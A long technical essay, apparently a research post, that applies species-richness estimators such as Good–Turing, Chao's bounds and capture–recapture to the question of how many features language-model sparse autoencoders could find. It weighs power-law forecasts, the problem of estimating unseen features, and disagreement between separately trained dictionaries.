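The match is surprisingly close. The table shows that the published slopes don't require a power law, and that an exponent means little unless the paper also gives the range of ranks. It doesn't prove that frequencies are lognormal, because the dictionaries differ in design and training, and a few slopes can't determine the shape of a curve. The R² values also suggest that the real curves are straighter than a lognormal.

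### Is the steep end a result of small samples?

Peter and Søgaard used only 100,000 tokens, but if tokens were independent, chance could explain very little of the drop among the rarest latents. Under an exact power law with a = 1.20, the rarest of the 16,384 latents would fire about 11 times in the sample. With a = 1.00, the rarest of the 65,536 would fire about 33 times. A latent with 11 expected firings has only about a one in 100,000 chance of never firing. Chance would leave a handful of latents with two or three firings, which is not enough to bend the whole end of the curve.

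But tokens in the same passage are not independent. Peter and Søgaard used contexts of up to 512 tokens, so the sample may have contained only about 200 passages. If a latent fires about ten times in any passage on its subject, eleven expected firings correspond to roughly one passage, and about a third of such latents would not appear in the sample at all. A small sample could then produce a steep drop.

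Counting again on 10 million tokens from many documents would show whether the drop is real, because a drop caused by sampling would shrink or disappear. Ayonrinde's results suggest that some of it is real. Ayonrinde describes counting firings over 100 million tokens, and the rarest latents still fell below the fitted curve.

Training may also explain the drop. Ayonrinde suggests that a latent that fires rarely gets fewer updates, becomes less useful and then fires even less. The dictionaries that Peter and Søgaard used may be especially prone to this because they were trained on only 50 million tokens. The drop also appears near the end of each of their dictionaries, even though the smallest ends at rank 16,000, which is only a quarter of the way through the largest. Because the drop moves with the dictionary's width, it is more likely to come from the dictionary than from the model's features.

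### Slopes below 1

In the model by Michaud and colleagues, the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−(1+α′)), so the slope of the rank plot is 1 + α′. From their slopes of 0.57 to 0.74, they concluded that α′ would be about 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent matched one feature. They seem to have read the slope as α′, since subtracting 1, as their definition requires, gives −0.43 to −0.26.

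The mistake matters because their model assumes that α′ is positive. The measured slopes don't support values of 0.5 to 0.7, which would make it quite plausible that common features take up most of a wide dictionary. Peter and Søgaard's exponents would put α′ between 0 and 0.2.

A slope below 1 also can't continue for ever. As with L0, the features' frequencies add up to the average number active on a token, which Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, call the activation density. If frequencies fall as i^(−a) with a below 1, the sum over the first N features is approximately

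C × N^(1−a) / (1 − a)

which grows without limit as N increases. At a = 0.57, a list 1,000 times longer would have about 20 times as many features active on each token. At a = 0.74, it would have about six times as many. An endless list would have infinitely many, which is impossible in a layer with a finite number of dimensions. Even at a = 1, the sum keeps growing, though only as the logarithm of N.

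Either the list of features must end, or the slope must eventually exceed 1. The measured curves are steeper at their rare ends, but if training causes the steepening, it is not evidence of where the features' own curve bends. That bend may lie among features that no dictionary has captured.

### The model, the text or the training

The most obvious source of a Zipf-like curve is the text, since word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law. A latent that responds to one word fires about as often as the word appears, and Clavié and colleagues classified about a third of their latents as tied to particular words. Ayonrinde suggests that features are units of meaning in the model's computation, much as words are in sentences, and that their frequencies might follow Zipf's law for similar reasons.

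However, such curves also appear outside text. *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens* (2026) cites work showing behaviour like Zipf's and Heaps' laws in the tokens that neural networks learn for compressing images. *Zipf's law arises naturally in structured, high-dimensional data* (2014) gives a general reason. When data depend on a hidden variable, such as the subject of a document, the overall frequencies can follow Zipf's law closely even if the frequencies for each value of that variable are far from it. Even randomly generated words follow the law. A Zipf-like curve is therefore poor evidence for any particular mechanism.

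Training also shapes the curve, sometimes deliberately. In one of Ayonrinde's designs, each latent must fire on a fixed number of tokens in every batch, and these quotas follow Zipf's law, so the researcher chooses the dictionary's firing frequencies during training. These quotas worked more than 10% better than equal ones on a measure of how well the language model performs with the reconstructed activations. This is evidence that features are not all equally common, but it doesn't show that Zipf's law holds exactly. The methods for reviving dead latents act only on the rare end of the curve.

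The earlier estimate of α′, based on how quickly language models improve with size, doesn't require a dictionary, but Liu and colleagues give a reason to doubt it. In their experiments with small networks, the rate of improvement depended directly on feature frequencies only when superposition was weak. When it was strong, the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions for many frequency distributions, though not for very steep ones. They found that real language models have strong superposition, and measured an exponent of 0.91 for how their loss falls with dimension. If so, many different frequency curves could produce the same rate of improvement.

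Comparing firing frequencies between trained and untrained models, using the same text and dictionary settings, could separate the text's contribution from the model's. If the curves were the same, the frequencies would reflect the text and the dictionary's training more than anything the language model had learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared other measures this way in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In many settings, dictionaries trained on transformers with random weights had latents about as easy to explain as those from trained models, and their reconstructions were about as good.

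## Why heavy tails keep the estimates from settling

Firing counts cannot set an upper limit on how many features a model has. Suppose a model has a million extra features, each active on one token in a trillion. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, they would together fire 0.1 times on average, so there is a 90% chance that none of them would appear. The frequency counts would then be the same as if the extra features did not exist. More text does not solve this, because a set of even rarer features could be missing from a larger sample just as easily.

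So no method can give a finite upper limit that is reliable for every possible population. Suppose a method's limit is at or above the true total in 95% of samples, whatever the population. The limit has to be high enough for a population with a million extra features that almost never fire. Samples from that population almost always look the same as samples from one without the extra features, so for the smaller population the limit must be at least a million too high in nearly 95% of samples. The same argument works for any number of extra features, as long as they fire rarely enough, so the limit must be infinite in about 95% of samples.

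I. J. Good thought that one could usually estimate only a lower bound on the number of species, because there could nearly always be a great many extremely rare ones. Mao and Lindsay quote him and prove a version of his claim. In their model, the frequencies are random draws from an unknown distribution, so the number of species seen gives a little information about the total. Even so, if a species has on average an even chance of appearing in the sample, a valid 95% upper limit must be infinite at least 60% of the time.

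They also construct a series of lower bounds that begins with Chao's. The first uses f1 and f2, the second f1 to f4, the third f1 to f6, and so on. With exact expected counts, the series rises to the true total, but with real data each further bound has a larger sampling error. In one of their examples, 1,825 genes were observed, 1,434 of them only once. The first five bounds on the total number of genes are about 5,900, 7,000, 7,300, 7,400 and 8,000. A cautious 95% lower confidence limit that makes no assumption about the distribution is only about 4,400.

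### Different populations, same counts

Populations of different sizes can be hard to tell apart even when they have no extremely rare members. Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, considered animals that differ in how easily traps catch them. Reasonable models of these differences can predict essentially the same observations from populations of very different sizes, so even a very large sample may not show which model is right.

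*Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) gives an example with five trapping nights and two models. In the first model, the log-odds of catching an animal on a given night follow a bell curve. In the second, the probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible type of curve between 0 and 1.

| Nights on which the animal was caught | Share of seen animals, first model | Share of seen animals, second model |
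|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.1% | 38.1% |
| 2 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 3 | 16.5% | 16.6% |
| 4 | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| 5 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| **Unseen animals per 100 seen** | **83** | **156** |

The counts don't show the difference because, with five nights, they depend on the distribution of the catching probability p only through the averages of p, p², p³, p⁴ and p⁵. If all five averages are smaller in one population than in another by the same factor, the traps catch a smaller share of its animals, but the frequency counts have the same proportions in both. Link uses this to construct two populations that no study of up to nine nights could distinguish. After nine nights, one has 11 unseen animals for every 100 seen, and the other has 19.

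Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006), in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, found that the counts determine the total within commonly used families of distributions. Link replied that the ambiguity arises between families, as Mao (2008) recounts in *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes*. A researcher who assumes the beta family can therefore estimate the total, but the counts may not show whether that assumption is right.

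Farcomeni and Tardella (2009) argue in *Identifiability of Population Size from Capture-Recapture Data with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities* that using the complete likelihood can overcome the problem. This likelihood also includes the probability of seeing as many animals as the study did. Mao and Lindsay had already included this probability in a closely related model, and doing so weakened their result only slightly.

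A sample of 100,000 tokens gives many more counts than five nights of trapping, so exact ties matter less for latents, but near ties among very rare features remain.

### Setting a minimum frequency

The usual remedy is to assume that every species has a frequency of at least 1/k. There can then be at most k species, because their frequencies add up to 1. The frequencies of latents add up to L0, the average number of latents active per token, so if L0 is 64, there can be at most 64 × k latents.

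Wu and Yang (2015), in *Chebyshev polynomials, moment matching, and optimal estimation of the unseen*, worked out how many draws an accurate estimate needs under this assumption. To come within εk of the true total, where ε is a small fraction, takes about

(k / log k) × log²(1/ε)

draws, up to a constant factor. With far fewer than k/log k draws, no method works reliably.

The estimator gives each seen species a weight that depends on how often it appeared. A species with frequency p then contributes an average error of e^(−np) P(p), where P is a polynomial determined by the weights. Since unseen species get no weight, P(0) has to be −1, yet P should be close to zero at every frequency a species might have. If every species has a frequency of at least 1/k, P can rise from −1 to nearly zero between 0 and 1/k, where there are no species. Chebyshev polynomials make the best possible use of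 this interval. Without a minimum frequency, the interval disappears and the estimator misses the rarest species.

If no species is rarer than one in a billion, k is one billion, and Wu and Yang's formulas suggest that estimating the number of species to within 1% of k requires between 70 million and 410 million draws. Just counting the species seen would require up to 4.6 billion. But 1% of k is 10 million species, however few there really are, so the guarantee would be useless if there were only 100,000 species. The guarantee is even looser for latents, because if each firing counts as one draw, a floor of one in a billion tokens makes k equal to 64 billion, and 1% of that is 640 million latents.

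A floor is also useful only if there are enough draws. Link gives a pair of populations in which every animal has at least a 5% chance of being caught during six nights. The two populations have identical expected counts, but one has 22 unseen animals per 100 seen and the other has 15.

### Could a network have such a floor?

No published work seems to derive a minimum frequency for a network's features. A minimum might exist because a network has a finite number of parameters, or because its training data are finite.

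The number of parameters might limit the number of features directly, which would make a floor unnecessary. If each feature needed 10,000 weights of its own, a model with 100 billion parameters could have at most 10 million features. But features in superposition share weights, and nobody has established a minimum number of weights per feature.

Training data give a more natural argument for a floor. Ten trillion tokens of training data probably contain no example of a property that occurs once in 100 trillion tokens, so a model trained on them could not have learned that property from examples. If learning a feature takes about 100 examples, the floor would be one token in 100 billion. By Wu and Yang's result, an estimate would then need a test sample on the order of 4 billion tokens. If 64 features fire per token, the floor alone would limit the model to 6.4 trillion features, which is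 too high a limit to be of much practical use.

The argument also holds only if features are about as common in the test text as in the training text. Developers often train a model further on small, specialized datasets. A feature that responds to a particular trigger phrase could be common in such a dataset and almost absent from ordinary text. Models can also respond in consistent ways to inputs unlike any they were trained on. The floor would not cover these features, which are among the most important for safety.

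### Forecasting with a power law

A researcher can allow for very rare features by assuming that their frequencies follow a power law with no lower cutoff and a tail index α between 0 and 1. This tail is heavy, meaning that lowering the frequency threshold keeps adding many more features. By Heaps' law, the number of features seen, S, then grows in proportion to n^α, where n is the sample size.

Good–Turing gives a simple way to estimate α. A count that grows as n^α increases by about αS/n with each further token. According to Good–Turing, the increase is f1/n. Setting the two equal gives

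α = f1/S

With r times as much further text, the seen count should grow by a factor of (1 + r)^α, so the forecast for the number of new features is

S × ((1 + r)^α − 1)

The ratio f1/S has a long history. Eriksson notes that Corbet had already remarked that it seemed to stay constant over time.

Favaro and Naulet (2021), in *Near-optimal estimation of the unseen under regularly varying tail populations*, were the first to work out how far ahead such forecasts can reach. They estimate α with a different, likelihood-based formula and assume that the frequencies follow the power law closely. The forecast is then reliable until log r reaches about n^(α/2)/√(log n), and no method can go further for all such populations. For a billion tokens and α = 0.5, the limit on r is very roughly 10^17, whereas forecasts without assumptions fail when r is around log n, or 21. The range is much shorter when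 α is small, with a limit of only about 2 for 100,000 tokens and α = 0.12. These figures ignore constant factors, so they show only the scale.

Eriksson proves that the simple ratio f1/S does at least as well, and extends the result to draws that each contain at most B species, without assuming that the species appear independently. The bound on the squared error is proportional to B. For a TopK dictionary with K = 64, B is 64, so the bound on the error itself is eight times as large as for draws that contain one species each.

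These guarantees depend on the power law being right. Favaro and Naulet tested their method on books, Wikipedia pages, emails and Twitter posts, and found it much more accurate than smoothed forecasts. They say this was expected because all these data follow power laws. Eriksson used a wider mix of data that included *Hamlet*, butterfly records, DNA fragments and packs of trading cards. On these, power-law forecasts were not consistently better than the others, even for large r, although f1/S usually did better than Favaro and Naulet's estimator.

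Favaro and Naulet also warn that data can rule out a power law but never fully confirm one, so researchers should look for outside evidence about the process that produces the data. Such evidence is weak for latents, because text, the model and the dictionary's training could each produce a Zipf-like curve.

There is a Bayesian version of the same idea. Balocchi, Favaro and Naulet (2022), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems*, review the Pitman–Yor process, a model in which the next draw shows a new species with probability

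(θ + αS) / (θ + n)

For a large sample, this is close to αS/n, as before. It has been proved that enough data will determine α but never the second parameter, θ, so conclusions about θ depend on the researcher's prior assumptions even with unlimited data. Because the model also assumes infinitely many species, it cannot estimate a finite total, though it can forecast new discoveries.

### Chao's estimate of an infinite total

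Under an endless power law, Chao's lower bound is a fixed multiple of the number of features already seen. The expected number of singletons is αS, and Mandelbrot's formula from the previous section gives α(1 − α)S/2 for the doubletons. Putting these into Chao's formula gives

f1² / (2 f2) = αS / (1 − α)

Adding S gives an estimated total of S/(1 − α). The true total is infinite, so this lower bound is correct, but it reflects the size of the sample more than the size of the population.

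| Rank exponent a | Tail index α | Chao's estimate of the total | Text needed to see more than this | Seen after 1,000 times as much text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 6 × S | 8.6 times as much | 316 × S |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 3 × S | 5.2 times as much | 100 × S |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 2 × S | 4 times as much | 32 × S |

The confidence interval can be narrow even when the estimate is far too low. Suppose there are infinitely many features, and their firing rates fall as the inverse square of their rank (a = 2). If a researcher has seen a million features, 500,000 of them once and 125,000 twice, Chao's formulas give an estimated total of two million with a standard error of about 4,100.

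The other estimators based on frequency counts have the same problem. Under a power law, each count is a fixed share of S, so the jackknife and ACE also give fixed multiples of S. Mao and Lindsay's successive bounds rise slowly. For a = 2, the first three are 2, 2.67 and 3.2 times S.

For the invented dictionary, the power-law forecast errs in the opposite direction. With 6,000 singletons among 50,000 latents, α is 0.12. The forecast for a doubled sample is about 4,300 new latents, within the Good–Toulmin range of 2,500 to 6,000. For 1,000 times as much text, the forecast is 50,000 × 1,000^0.12, or about 114,500 latents in all, but the dictionary has only 65,536. The forecast exceeds that number at around 950,000 tokens. Chao's formula gave a total of 55,143, which was too low.

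This error arises because the dictionary has a finite number of latents, while a power law implies an endless supply. The high ratio of doubletons to singletons had already ruled this out. Chance contributes little to the error. If latents fire independently, α has a standard error of about 0.0015, which changes the long forecast by about 1%.

A small error in α matters more the further the forecast extends. If α is too high by 0.1, the predicted seen count is twice what it should be after 1,000 times as much text, and more than six times what it should be for an extension from 100,000 tokens to 10 trillion. Peter and Søgaard measured rank exponents of 1.00 to 1.20, which correspond to between 316-fold and 1,000-fold growth in the seen count for 1,000 times as much text. The slopes below 1 in other dictionaries give no usable forecast of this kind.

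### Plotting the estimate against sample size

Plotting Chao's estimate against subsample size, as suggested earlier, can also help to tell a finite list from an endless one. Under an endless power law, f1/S stays at α, and Chao's estimate keeps rising in proportion to S. If the list is finite, f1/S eventually falls towards zero, and the estimate levels off.

The table compares two hypothetical populations of features. In both, a feature's frequency falls as the inverse square of its rank, except among the most common features. The first stops at one million features, the rarest of which fires on one token in a billion, while the second continues to infinitely many.

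| Tokens | Seen, finite list | f1/S, finite list | Chao's total, finite list | Chao's total, endless list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 55,000 | 0.49 | 107,000 | 112,000 |
| 10 million | 167,000 | 0.47 | 307,000 | 354,000 |
| 100 million | 462,000 | 0.40 | 708,000 | 1.1 million |
| 1 billion | 911,000 | 0.15 | 988,000 | 3.5 million |
| 10 billion | 1,000,000 | 0.00 | 1,000,000 | 11.2 million |

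At one million tokens, the two populations are almost indistinguishable. A researcher who found a ratio of 0.49 could easily mistake the finite list for an endless power law with α = 0.49. The difference becomes clear at around 100 million tokens, when the sample contains nearly half of the finite list and even the rarest feature in it has a 10% chance of having fired.

The estimate can level off while it still misses most of the features. Suppose 50,000 features each fire at least once per 10,000 tokens on average, and a million others each fire once per trillion. Chao's estimate would stay near 50,000 from about 200,000 tokens to 10 million. By a billion tokens, about 1,000 of the rare features would have appeared, nearly all of them only once, and the estimate would jump to several hundred thousand.

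For a single dictionary, the curve always levels off at the number of live latents, however many features have no latent.

### A million kinds of microbes or a trillion

Microbial ecologists disagree by a factor of about a million over how far such curves extend. In *More support for Earth's massive microbiome*, Lennon and Locey defend an estimate of about a trillion species. The estimate combines a lognormal model of how common species are with scaling laws that relate a sample's diversity to the number of individuals in it, patterns they had extended from existing samples to the whole planet.

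The statistician Amy Willis objected in 2016 that extrapolating abundance curves has no predictive power for microbial diversity, and Locey and Lennon published a reply defending their approach. Louca and colleagues later estimated that there are only about a million kinds of bacteria and archaea, from a census covering some 500 studies and 35,000 sites.

Lennon and Locey reanalysed this census in 2020. They criticized the richness estimators behind the lower figure and found that the census followed scaling laws consistent with those in their earlier data. One of the paper's reviewers, Alvaro Sanchez, described the question as apparently far from resolved. Even a pattern that holds up well in a second large dataset may not continue far beyond the data, and the same is true of a straight line in a plot of firing frequencies.

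### Missing mass and features above a threshold

The missing mass can still be estimated however heavy the tail is, because Good–Turing makes no assumption about how many rare features exist. In the population above, which has infinitely many features, a sample of one million tokens contains about 28,000 singletons, so the next token should show 0.028 new features on average. If features fire independently, the typical error is less than 1% of this estimate.

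Researchers can also put an upper bound on the number of unseen features with a frequency of x or higher. Each of these features adds at least x to the missing mass, so their expected number is at most the missing mass divided by x. The invented dictionary has a missing mass of 0.06, so on average no more than about 600 of its unseen latents can have a frequency of one in 10,000 or higher.

The doubletons can give a tighter bound. If a feature's frequency is at least x, its expected number of firings λ is at least nx, so its chance of staying silent, e^(−λ), cannot exceed λ² e^(−λ)/(nx)². Adding up over all such features gives an expected number of at most

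2 f2 / (nx)²

For the same threshold, nx is 10 and the bound is 70 latents instead of 600. At a threshold of one in 100,000, the singletons give the better bound, about 6,000 latents.

Unlike Chao's formula, these are upper bounds, and they hold no matter how many rarer features exist. They still require independent draws, and they cover only features that have a latent. Lowering the threshold takes more tokens, because a feature with frequency p needs about 3/p tokens to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. That is 300,000 tokens for a frequency of one in 100,000 and 3 billion for one in a billion.

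## Treating separately trained dictionaries as capture and recapture

Training a second dictionary can reveal features for which the first has no latent, which running the first on more text cannot do. If a researcher trains the second on the same activations with a different seed and most of its latents match those of the first, the training method has probably found most of what it can find. If most of the latents differ, each dictionary must be missing many features.

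Biologists count animals in this way. They catch N1 animals, mark them and let them go. Later they catch N2 animals, m of which carry a mark. If all animals are equally easy to catch, the marked share of the second catch, m/N2, should be about the same as the marked share of the whole population, N1/N. Solving for N gives

N = N1 × N2 / m

This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimator. The Danish biologist C. G. J. Petersen marked plaice in the 1890s, and the American Frederick Lincoln described the formula in 1930 in a study of waterfowl. The estimator also works for two lists of species. If two botanists each find 100 plant species in a wood and 99 species are on both lists, the estimated total is 101, but if only five are on both lists, it is 2,000.

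For dictionaries, each training run is a survey, and a latent counts as recaptured if the other dictionary has a very similar one. If both dictionaries have width W and share a fraction s of their latents, the estimate is W/s, which can exceed the width of a single dictionary. This estimates how many different latents the training method could find, which may differ from the number of features in the model.

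### Two runs and nine runs

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* gives the best-known measurements. The runs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. To compare two dictionaries, the researchers used the Hungarian algorithm to pair each latent in one with a different latent in the other so that the total cosine similarity was as high as possible. They did this once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7, meaning the directions were at most about 46 degrees apart.

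The 30% overlap between the Llama 3 8B dictionaries of 131,072 latents implies a total of about 437,000 features. If latents are independent, the standard error is about 1,500, which is less than the error from rounding the overlap to 30%. The 42% overlap between dictionaries of 32,768 latents trained on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, implies a total of about 78,000.

The researchers also trained seven more dictionaries on Pythia-160M, which can be used to check the second estimate. If every feature were equally easy to find, each run would find any given one with a probability of 0.42, and only 0.58⁸, or 1.3%, of one run's latents would be missing from all eight others. In fact, about 35% were missing. The second run added new latents equal to 58% of the dictionary's width, and each of the next seven added at least 35%, so the nine runs together contain at least 132,000 distinct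 latents. This is far more than the estimated total of 78,000.

### Dead latents and the choice of k

The estimate is also sensitive to latents that do nothing. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK dictionaries of 8,192 latents on the even smaller Pythia-70M, with three seeds for each of three values of k, the number of latents active per token. They called a latent stable if both other runs had a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. After a billion training tokens, about 64% of latents were stable at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but only 3.4% at k = 256.

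Many latents at k = 256 were dead. Only 21% fired at least 100 times in a test on 1.31 million tokens, compared with 97% at k = 64. The table shows Lincoln–Petersen estimates with and without the latents that fired fewer than 100 times, on the assumption that all stable latents fired at least that often. The estimates are a little too high because they use only the stable latents as the overlap between two runs, and the true overlap is somewhat larger.

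| k | Stable latents | Latents firing at least 100 times | Estimate from all latents | Estimate from firing latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 5,260 | 7,970 | 12,800 | 12,100 |
| 128 | 4,560 | 7,320 | 14,700 | 11,800 |
| 256 | 280 | 1,750 | 240,000 | 11,000 |

Dead latents add to both catches but not to the overlap. Because the formula multiplies the two catches, including the dead latents at k = 256 raises the estimate more than twentyfold. The overlap is low even without them, since only about 16% of the firing latents were stable at that setting.

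The three estimates in the last column all come to about 12,000 features for this layer, but they are based on the assumption that every feature is equally easy to find. The nine runs on Pythia-160M show how wrong that assumption can be.

### Features that every run finds

Let q_j be the probability that a training run finds feature j. If runs are independent, the expected catch is Σ q_j and the expected overlap is Σ q_j², so the estimate is approximately

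(Σ q_j)² / Σ q_j²

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which is also used to derive Chao's bound, this is at most the number of features that have a chance of being found, and equals it only if all the q_j are the same. Suppose that every run finds the same 10,000 easy features and has a 10% chance of finding each of 90,000 hard ones. Each dictionary then has about 19,000 latents, of which about 10,900 are shared, and the estimate is about 33,000 features instead of 100,000.

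Theory gives reason to expect a more extreme result. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that a model's representations are sparse sums of a fixed set of features. They prove that, under certain conditions, a well-trained dictionary recovers the features most prevalent in its training data. Two dictionaries of the same width trained on the same data would then find the same features, and the estimated number of features would equal that width, however many others the model had. Training the dictionaries on different text would reduce the overlap. In the paper's experiments with five text collections, dictionaries trained on different collections shared between 26% and 59% of their latents.

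Measuring the probabilities directly requires many runs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* describes 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents, trained on the same layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one run, the researchers counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of runs, which gives a Lincoln–Petersen estimate of about 21,800 features.

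Individual latents varied widely around that average. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%. If a run has at most a 5% chance of finding each hard-to-find feature, it should find at most one in twenty of them on average, so the roughly 1,600 latents in the lower group imply at least 32,000 features of this kind. Adding the dictionary's other latents gives at least 47,000, more than twice the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. This calculation assumes that each hard-to-find latent is a separate feature.

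### Does firing frequency decide what a run finds?

If runs mainly missed features that fire rarely, we could use frequency counts from text to tell which features were hard to find. Lim and colleagues tested how well firing frequency predicts whether a latent is stable. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stable latent ranks above a randomly chosen unstable one, so guessing scores 0.5. At k = 64, firing frequency alone scored 0.610. A combination of six statistics from a single run scored 0.869, and removing frequency from the six did not change the score.

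The best single predictor of a latent's stability, with a score of 0.816, was its average similarity to the ten nearest latents in its own dictionary. Latents with more similar neighbors were more stable, although the researchers had expected isolated latents to be more stable because they would have fewer alternatives.

The test left out latents that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, so it shows little about the rarest ones. The other studies did find some relation to frequency. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%. Across the nine runs on Pythia-160M, the most frequent latents tended to appear in every run and the least frequent in only one, but many unshared latents fired more often than the average shared one.

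A feature can therefore be common in text and still be hard to learn in training. Singletons in a text sample and latents that appear in only one run are evidence of different kinds of rarity, and a researcher can't use one to correct for the other.

### Different cuts of the same subspace

Hard-to-find latents make the Lincoln–Petersen estimate too low if each one is a separate feature. But two runs can also cover the same part of activation space with different sets of directions. Few latents will then match even though neither run has missed anything, and the estimate will be too high.

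The GPT-2 experiments suggest that this happens. The decoder directions of the unstable latents occupied fewer dimensions than those of an equal number of stable ones. Individual unstable directions rarely reappeared in another run, but the main axes of the subspace they occupied in one run accounted for the unstable directions of another almost as well as for those of the first.

The same researchers reproduced the effect with artificial 32-dimensional activations built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Dictionaries trained with different seeds found the other 80 almost every time, but each latent for the 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another dictionary. If each dictionary has 100 latents, the estimated total is about 118 features instead of 100. For the plane alone, the estimate is 80 instead of 20.

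For GPT-2, this could mean that most of the 32,000 hard features are different ways of dividing up a much smaller set. The researchers don't claim that every unstable latent arises this way. Automatically generated descriptions of unstable latents were often about word fragments, such as words starting with "Tor". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of these descriptions and 11% of those for stable latents. A model might have thousands of features for different word fragments, or a few dimensions for spelling that each run divides up differently.

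Lim and colleagues checked whether a matched latent was the same feature or just a nearby direction in a shared subspace. Matched latents fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had almost no correlation. This is good evidence that the matches are genuine, but it doesn't show whether an unmatched latent is a new feature, which the estimate depends on.

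Poor training also reduces overlap. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested TopK dictionaries on artificial data. The directions they found had an average cosine of 0.98 to the true ones with 3,072 features, but only 0.18 with 12,288. Dictionaries that have missed most of the features will share few latents, so the formula will give a huge population estimate.

The Lincoln–Petersen estimate for dictionaries can err in either direction, so it is neither a lower nor an upper bound. An overlap of 30% could mean that the network has many features, or that it has only a few, which the dictionaries describe in different ways.

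### What counts as a match

Biologists can see whether an animal is marked, but researchers have to choose a rule for deciding whether two latents match. Three recent studies report overlap under more than one rule.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared a dictionary trained on 50 million tokens of activations from Gemma 2 2B with one trained on 500 million. Pairing latents by encoder and by decoder gave the same partner for 83% of latents, but only 29% also had cosines above 0.7. The number of latents counted as matched therefore depends heavily on the matching rule, although this comparison varied the amount of training data rather than the seed.

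Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained dictionaries with three seeds on images of handwritten digits. The overlap was 48% when a match required only similar decoder directions, but 1.7% when it also required similar encoder directions and agreement between the two pairings.

In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested on two image models whether removing a latent changed the model's output in nearly the same way as removing its partner. Many pairs with similar directions failed this test.

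| Dictionaries | Overlap, looser rule | Overlap, stricter rule | Estimated total, looser rule | Estimated total, stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (Ghosh and colleagues) | 83% | 29% | 1.2 × width | 3.5 × width |
| Handwritten digits (Jedryszek and Crook) | 48% | 1.7% | 2.1 × width | 57 × width |
| SigLIP, layer 11 (Li) | 52% | 41% | 1.9 × width | 2.4 × width |
| DINOv2, layer 6 (Li) | 20% | 12% | 5.0 × width | 8.4 × width |

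There is no obviously correct rule for deciding when latents from two dictionaries are the same feature. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can have identical decoder directions and never fire on the same input, or fire identically while their directions are at right angles. This is possible even if both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly.

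Matching can also go wrong when the first dictionary represents a feature with one latent and the second splits it into several. If three latents each take an equal share of the original latent's squared activations, each has a similarity of √(1/3), or 0.58, to the original's firing pattern. With a cut-off of 0.7, none of them counts as a match, so the second dictionary seems to lack a feature that it represents completely. If the rule instead compares decoder directions and all three point the same way as the original, one-to-one pairing matches only one of them and counts the other two as new features.

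The training recipe can change the estimate even more than the matching rule. Jedryszek and Crook also trained TopK dictionaries with and without a small penalty on large weights, using the same activations from one layer of Pythia-70M in both cases. Without the penalty, fewer than 2% of the 16,384 latents were shared under the strict rule, which implies a total of more than 800,000 features. With it, most latents died, and about 35% of the survivors were shared. One such dictionary had 1,699 live latents, which implies a total of about 4,900 features. They suspect that much of the penalty's benefit comes from reducing the dictionary to a more suitable size.

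The share of unstable latents also depends on the type of dictionary. On GPT-2, 10% of the latents were unstable in TopK dictionaries with 64 active latents. Dictionaries trained with a penalty on activity had only 0.3% at a similar level of sparsity, but they reconstructed the activations less well.

### Training runs as sampling units

With more than two runs, a researcher can treat each run as a draw and apply Chao2, the incidence version of Chao's lower bound. Here n is the number of runs, f1 is the number of distinct latents found by exactly one run, and f2 is the number found by exactly two. For two runs of equal width, Chao2 equals the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. With more runs, it depends mainly on the latents that are hardest to find, so those that are easy to find distort it less.

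The figures Lim and colleagues give for three runs on Pythia-160M allow a rough calculation. Each dictionary had 12,288 latents, about 11,710 of which fired often enough to include. In a typical run, about 8,260 of these had a match in both other runs, 1,850 had a match in one, and 1,600 had none. Over the three runs, f1 is 3 × 1,600 = 4,800. A latent found by two runs is counted in both dictionaries, so f2 is 3 × 1,850/2, or about 2,780. Adding the 8,260 latents found by all three runs gives about 15,840 distinct latents.

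For any two of these runs, Lincoln–Petersen gives about 14,900, which is fewer than the three runs have already found. Chao2 adds

(2/3) × 4,800² / (2 × 2,780) ≈ 2,760

unseen latents, for a total of about 18,600. The factor (n − 1)/n hardly mattered for 100,000 tokens, but it reduces this estimate of the unseen latents by a third.

Unequal chances of being found can only make Chao2 too low on average, as with text. Different cuts of the same subspace push it up, because they produce latents that appear in only one run. Like false singletons in a text sample, these latents inflate f1, which the formula squares. If half of the 4,800 singletons were different cuts of features already found, the estimated number of unseen latents would fall from 2,760 to 690.

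Plotting the number of distinct latents against the number of runs gives an accumulation curve. If it flattens, further runs of the same kind will find few new latents. If it keeps rising, there may be many features that each run has only a small chance of finding, or the runs may keep dividing the same subspaces in new ways.

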